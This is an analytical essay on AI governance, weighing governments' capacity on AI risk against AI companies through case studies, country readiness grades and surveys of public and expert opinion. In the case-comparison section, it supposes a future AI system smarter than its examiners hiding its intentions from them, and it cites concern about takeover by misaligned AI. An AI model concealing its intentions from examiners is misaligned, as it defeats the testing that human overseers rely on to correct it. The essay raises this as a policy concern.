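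The government learned of the danger because the companies chose to report it, and some officials understood it well enough to respond. The NSA probably has more expertise in this field than any other American agency, so lack of skill was not the obstacle. But as far as the public record shows, it could only make requests. A less responsible company might not have reported the weaknesses at all.

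The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research, because discoveries are unlikely to stay in one country or a few companies. If five other groups each had an independent 20% chance of finding the same weakness within a year, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If one did, a pause by two American companies would leave defenders less prepared. The NSA may also have a reason to keep secret a weakness that the public would rather have fixed, because it breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones.

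### Grading countries

Looking at a few institutions in detail may give a misleading picture of governments in general. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are for risks from frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The conference is an international organization based in China. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind the study, and many of the study's contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes.

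The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether a regulator had restricted an AI product since 2024, and used the answers to grade it on 22 indicators. Grades run from S, the highest, through A, B and C to D. To get a grade, a country must meet all of its conditions, and doing well elsewhere does not make up for missing one. An S for controlling how companies deploy AI, for example, requires an approval or filing requirement, compulsory safety measures, published access controls, a way to suspend a system and a record of having restricted one. The researchers treat S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

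| Area | Share of grades that are S or A | Weakest indicator, with countries at S or A out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% | Resources and ability to implement policy (7) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and detecting odd behaviour (6) |
| International cooperation | 41% | Sharing information on risks and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
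| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Governing data, supply chains and open models (5) |

About 39% of the grades are S or A. Governments do best at setting standards, monitoring risks and joining international bodies, and worst at controlling what companies deploy and learning from accidents. Of the four abilities, they are better at watching than at carrying things out. The 13 high-income countries do better overall than the middle- and low-income groups, which are similar to each other, so money seems to help but does not explain every difference.

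The study gives no total scores and says it should not be read as a ranking, so it cannot settle whether the US, Britain or China is most competent. It leaves out military AI. It also counts only what researchers could find in public, so secret work, such as the American classified tests under Order 14409, would not improve a government's grades, however good it was. A published guide might improve them even if nobody used it.

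Adams and colleagues cover more countries, but their subject is broader and includes workers' rights, children and the environment. They score 135 countries on their protections, with an average of about 35 out of 100. They found that 126 governments have made some commitment on responsible AI, but only 28 have set up independent oversight bodies. The researchers found evidence of implementation for 55% of active frameworks overall and 45% of those in developing countries. Their data end in September 2025.

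These figures resemble the Stanford audit's result of under 40%, though the three studies measured different things. In each, governments announced more than anyone could later confirm they had done. Poor record-keeping may explain some of the gap. But the index also found that only 18% of countries require the government to disclose the automated systems it uses, and adopting such a rule takes little technical skill.

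### What held each government back

The table gives a rough judgement of each case.

| Case | What the government did best | What it did worst | What it mainly lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Seeing dangers in unreleased models | Acting on them without a company's consent | Legal power |
| CAISSI | Skilled tests on a small budget | Keeping leaders and informing the public | Money and political will |
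| Order 14409 | Designing a framework in two months | Letting anyone check the results | Legal power and outside scrutiny |
| Order 14110 | Meeting many deadlines | Surviving a change of president | A law behind most of it |
| EU AI Act | Passing binding rules | Having standards and staff ready | Time and specialists, then some of the will |
| Chip controls | Making advanced chips scarcer in China | Tracing smuggled chips | Money, then a steady policy |
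| California's suit | Acting within months | Preventing the harm | Independent information beforehand |
| Cryptography request | Understanding the danger | Making companies comply | Legal power |

Lack of skill is rarely the main problem in these cases, except in the EU's standards and the first chip rule. This may surprise people who think officials can't understand AI, but the cases favour the officials. Testing hacking ability, for example, is relatively easy because an attack either works or fails. Nobody has yet asked a government to decide whether a system smarter than its examiners is hiding its intentions, and the British institute's record is little evidence of how well it would do at that task.

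A shortage of money is the easiest problem to solve. Raising CAISI's allocation to $100 million would cost each American about 26 cents more a year. Legal power is harder to get because it takes legislation. A lack of political will is harder still to overcome, because a government that does not want to restrain AI will seldom hire the people, approve the money or pass the laws needed to do so.

There is least evidence about governments' ability to keep secrets. Companies have shared unreleased models with two governments and serious cryptographic weaknesses with one, but a theft might stay hidden for years. Officials have also mostly tested models through controlled access while the companies kept the weights, which a national project would have to guard itself.

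### Building competence and losing it

The British institute grew from one researcher to more than 30 in less than a year, and within about 17 months of Hogarth's arrival it had published a pre-release test of a leading model. This is a reason to doubt that a government needs a decade to become competent at a new task, although the institute had money from the start, the prime minister's support, permission to offer higher salaries than usual and a leader whom researchers respected. Licensing every frontier developer or inspecting data centres around the world would also take far more people than the dozens needed to test models, and a government might not recruit them as quickly.

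Competence can disappear faster than it grows. Suppose a new unit hires 30 specialists a year and loses 15% of its existing staff each year. It will have 30 people after one year, about 77 after three and about 111 after five. If it then stops hiring and half the staff leave each year, it will have about 28 people after two years, fewer than it had after its first. The loss of competence may also be greater than the drop in headcount, because the people with the best offers elsewhere tend to leave first.

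The American record partly fits this pattern. The first director of the AI Safety Institute left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. That month the new administration began dismissing thousands of probationary federal employees, who were usually in their first year or two. These workers are the easiest to dismiss, so people hired during Biden's push for AI specialists were especially exposed. In October 2026, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary in Federal News Network, argued that the government must start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

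CAISSI is a partial exception, since it continued to evaluate models through two changes of name and several changes of leadership. It kept much of its skill, but it became less able to protect people because it lost other things that make testing useful, including a permanent director and permission to tell the public what its testers had found.

Britain also changed its government in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservatives who had founded the institute. Labour changed the institute's name and narrowed its focus toward security, but kept the staff and the funding, though no law required it to. Both parties thought the institute was useful, and by then it had experts, tools that other researchers used and working relationships with the companies. The American unit was a few months younger, much smaller and more closely associated with one president's policy when the US administration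 changed.

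## Whether beliefs about government drove the choice of strategy

People who doubt government's competence and rely on AI companies for AI safety may have chosen that strategy because of their doubts. But they may also have come to doubt government after taking a job at an AI company, or they may expect advanced AI to arrive too soon for any law to matter. Opinion surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they show that people's confidence in government is only loosely related to what they want it to do.

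### What the public and AI experts say

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, reported two Pew Research Center surveys. One covered a representative sample of 5,410 US adults in August 2024. The other, between August and October, covered 1,013 people who had written or presented work for 21 AI conferences. Its results represent only the people who replied. Pew asked how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 adults the same questions in February 2026. The party figures come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

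| Group (parties include leaners) | Little or no confidence in government | Little or no confidence in companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2024 | 53% | 55% |
| US adults, 2024 | 62% | 59% |
| US adults, 2026 | 67% | 59% |
| Republicans, 2024 and 2026 | 70%, then 61% | 60%, then 53% |
| Democrats, 2024 and 2026 | 54%, then 74% | 59%, then 65% |

Low confidence in the government did not turn people against regulation. In 2024, 56% of the experts worried more that the government would do too little about AI than that it would do too much. Since 53% had low confidence in the government, at least 9% held both views (53 + 56 − 100), and the overlap is probably much larger. One university researcher told Pew that members of Congress "don't understand it at all" but that regulating AI was very important.

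The wording also mixes ability with willingness. People who expect officials to go easy on AI companies may say that the government will not regulate effectively, even if they think its staff are excellent.

The change between 2024 and 2026 suggests that many people were judging whoever was in power. A change in federal agencies' ability to regulate AI would not explain why trust rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. The reversal had also appeared by March 2025, when President Trump had been in office for about two months, too short a time to build a record. In another Pew survey from that month, cited by The Next Web (2026), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI.

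Support for regulation seems steadier than confidence in the regulator. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. They also preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns on AI safety, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

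*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) comes closer to testing the link. In its experiment in seven countries, people who trusted government more were more likely to prefer public to private authority over AI, but even people who trusted technology companies slightly preferred government. Trust can also differ between parts of government. In an older American survey, summarized in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), respondents trusted the military and university researchers most to develop AI, and trusted government institutions less than technology companies. Someone with those views might support a military project and oppose a licensing agency.

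### What people in the field say

Surveys of people who work on AI safety usually cover timelines and danger, and seldom the quality of government. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. The think tank asked for their overall plan for managing advanced AI, what they thought of funding 53 possible goals, how large they thought the risk was, and when they expected such AI to arrive. It did not list confidence in government among its topics. It circulated the detailed results separately, with rules on sharing them. The survey ended about when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it records what the field thought before most politicians took an interest in AI.

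*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a private summit in 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and their median date for AGI was 2033. Asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. One commenter objected that the attendees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and that some had read memos promoting certain priorities before they answered.

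*Poll Results on AGI*, a small undated poll on the forum LessWrong, included a question about government ability. Of those who voted, 60% agreed that a large enough AI catastrophe could move the US government to carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that removes the danger, and 75% expected a company or university laboratory to build AGI before any state did. People with both opinions would have a good reason to work with companies, unrelated to government incompetence, because they expect the dangerous systems to appear there.

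Experience inside government does not seem to produce much confidence in it. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. The respondents widely supported guardrails on AI but had low confidence that institutions were ready to provide them. They saw speed of response, legal frameworks and coordination as greater weaknesses than technology. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and the respondents were not a random sample, but their doubts are hard to dismiss as outsiders' prejudice.

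### Timelines and the difficulty of alignment

Expected AGI dates affect priorities. Among the summit guests, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less. Expected dates explained much less about how dangerous the guests thought AI was. The correlation was −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

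However, people who expect advanced AI soon can reach opposite conclusions about strategy. Some may favour working with companies because there is little time to pass a law, while others may favour a halt because there is little time to solve alignment. MIRI and most people at AI companies differ more in how hard they think alignment is than in their opinions of Congress.

### Ties to companies

In Pew's survey of experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in business. The two groups had similar confidence in government. If doubts about government drove people to work at companies, one would expect the experts in business to have less confidence in government than those at universities. Most of the experts surveyed did not work on AI safety, so the pattern may not hold for the people who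 chose between the strategies.

Friendships and family ties matter in a small field, because someone who knows the people at a company well may find it easier to trust their judgement than that of an unknown official. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Karnofsky joined its board and disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. None of this shows that his reasons for caution about government were insincere.

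Working for an AI company is also widely acceptable among people who worry about AI. In *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (2025), between 67% and 74% of 27 voters on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it was all right to work at one in some capacity, and about half of those accepted even work on making AI more capable. With so few voters, this is weak evidence.

### What funders paid for

Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest donor, funded policy research as well as companies. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which studies AI and other technologies for policymakers. That was nearly twice its grant to OpenAI. When it explained its early grants on AI governance, it said it was hard to know which goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. It later commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey to help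 with this problem. A funder that does not know what to ask governments for will naturally fund research and training first, however competent it thinks officials are.

Donors' money sometimes goes to strategies that do not match their own view of the state. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who distrusts any single powerful authority, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The institute has since campaigned for government licensing. The gift came two years before Buterin published his own plan for decentralized defence, so it is poor evidence of what he wanted governments to do.

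Funders decide which strategies have full-time staff, and their decisions may matter more than the beliefs of most people in the field. Their influence is hard to measure because they publish the grants they make more often than the proposals they reject.

### What politicians would hear

Before ChatGPT, few politicians would have listened to a warning about superintelligence, and few people in AI safety knew how to lobby them. Most people in the field were computer scientists, mathematicians and philosophers, who could immediately be useful at a laboratory. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They thought the movement's mistakes included supporting the leading AI companies and "historically ignoring policy". Ignoring policy is different from examining it and rejecting it, so these answers suggest that the choice came more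 from habit and background than from a considered judgement about government. Nobody from MIRI took part, and the sample was too small to show how common these opinions were.

The habit was slow to change. In 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about good safety practice for *New Survey*. The practices the experts strongly supported, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and outside audits, were steps for AI developers to take.

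Leicht says access suddenly improved in 2023 because politicians knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Safety advocates could explain it and add their own policy advice. By early 2025 politicians had heard from many other people, thought they understood the subject and could easily look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Leicht also traces the movement's weak public support to an early decision by effective altruists to persuade elites instead of the general public. Such a decision can limit a movement's strategy for years, whatever its members think of government.

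### The same opinion, different strategies

If a low opinion of government determined strategy, people who shared it should mostly agree about what to do. They do not.

| Person | Doubt about government | Strategy | Belief that does more to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | It fails at much easier tasks | International halt | Nobody will solve alignment in time |
| Aschenbrenner | It will be late and clumsy | National project | Companies cannot guard a decisive weapon |
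| Karnofsky in 2023 | It cannot drop bad rules | Wait before regulating heavily | Nobody yet knows what good rules are |
| Landau-Taylor | It will use AI for war | Avoid alerting officials to AI's power | Official attention speeds AI up |

The doubts in the table differ, and the last is about aims rather than competence. But Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner make much the same complaint about government competence and reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether the US should build superintelligence.

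One person can combine strategies. Krakovna expected little of institutions and worked at DeepMind. In March 2023 she also signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause for six months and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not.

MIRI's move to campaigning for a halt is the clearest case of a change in strategy without a better opinion of government. A less clear case is a donor who explained in 2024 why they had started to favour AI policy. They had once been even more pessimistic about policy than about technical research. They changed their mind partly because alignment research seemed too slow, and partly because regulation had won more political support than they expected. Their belief about the government's willingness to act therefore helped change their strategy, but they did not say that officials had become more skilled.

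### When governments changed

Safety advocates in Britain began lobbying the government before it had much expertise in AI. Leicht credits Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with them for both the British institute and the first AI safety summit, so they were already lobbying when the responsible department had one frontier AI researcher. They had noticed the government's interest. The institute began work in 2023, the same year the field turned towards government, but its skill came too late to explain that turn. It probably did help to persuade some company researchers to join the institute.

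The federal government's interest in AI safety collapsed in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order. If beliefs about government had driven the movement's strategy, it should then have turned back to the companies. Some advocates proposed large changes, but mostly in how to deal with governments. Leicht warned against renaming AI safety "AI security" without changing the agenda, and advised the movement to save its political capital and stay away from state bills. Whittlestone suggested policies that would also serve politicians' other goals, such as AI-assisted vaccine development and preparation for crises. Supporters of state laws kept campaigning and won in California and New York that year.

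In the February 2026 summit survey, after a year of this, the guests still ranked advocacy and policy above technical work. But they were judging where extra resources would help most, so some may have chosen policy because it was going badly.

Federal interest returned in June 2026 with Order 14409 and talk of public stakes in AI companies. That month, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far but reported that the safety community was divided over whether it was good enough. Anthropic also called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Its stated reason was about timelines, that self-improving AI might be closer than many people believed.

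### Beliefs that follow the strategy

People may also adopt the view of government that suits what they already do, which could make survey results misleading. In a hypothetical group of 100 people entering the field, 50 join AI companies purely because of the work and 50 go elsewhere. Half of each group doubts government at the start. Over the next few years, 40% of the company staff who trusted government lose that trust, perhaps because their colleagues complain about it. Doubters then make up 70% of the company group (25 + 10 out of 50) and 50% of the others. A survey would find a gap of 20 points, although nobody chose a job because of their opinion of government.

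Only repeated surveys of the same people, starting before they chose their jobs, could properly show whether beliefs about government shaped their strategy or the reverse. Some individual histories help a little. The donor who turned to policy in 2024 built a numerical model to compare it with technical research, but admitted to deciding first. If the model had favored technical research, the donor would have adjusted it, and would have changed their mind only if no reasonable adjustment reversed the result. Few people are so candid, but many estimates of government competence in this debate are imprecise enough to adjust in the same way.

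Yudkowsky is harder to explain this way. He published his theory of failing institutions in 2017, about six years before MIRI made an international agreement its main aim. If MIRI had been fitting its beliefs to its strategy, it would have started praising governments in 2023, but it did not.

### How much the beliefs explain

One way to test whether a belief drove a strategy is to imagine changing only the belief and ask whether the strategy would change too. If Yudkowsky became confident in governments, he would still want a halt, but he would expect it to work. Aschenbrenner would still want a national project. Their doubts about government competence affect how hopeful they are but have little effect on what they recommend. The same is probably true of many company researchers, who went where they expected AGI to appear and where they could use their skills.

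Beliefs about government had more influence among people who accepted some regulation but disagreed about its form and timing. If Karnofsky had thought in 2023 that governments could easily repeal bad rules, he would have lost one of his main reasons for waiting. Anthropic's doubts about inexperienced officials also helped reshape SB 1047, but the company had a commercial interest in lighter rules, so those doubts may not fully explain its position.

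Doubts about government's aims are the most likely to have determined a strategy. Landau-Taylor's advice would make little sense if he expected officials to use AI carefully. One summit guest changed priorities because they believed parts of government were competent. The guest thought national security agencies would probably handle AI-enabled bioterrorism, and so wanted safety groups to concentrate on the risk of an authoritarian state, which those same agencies were more likely to create.
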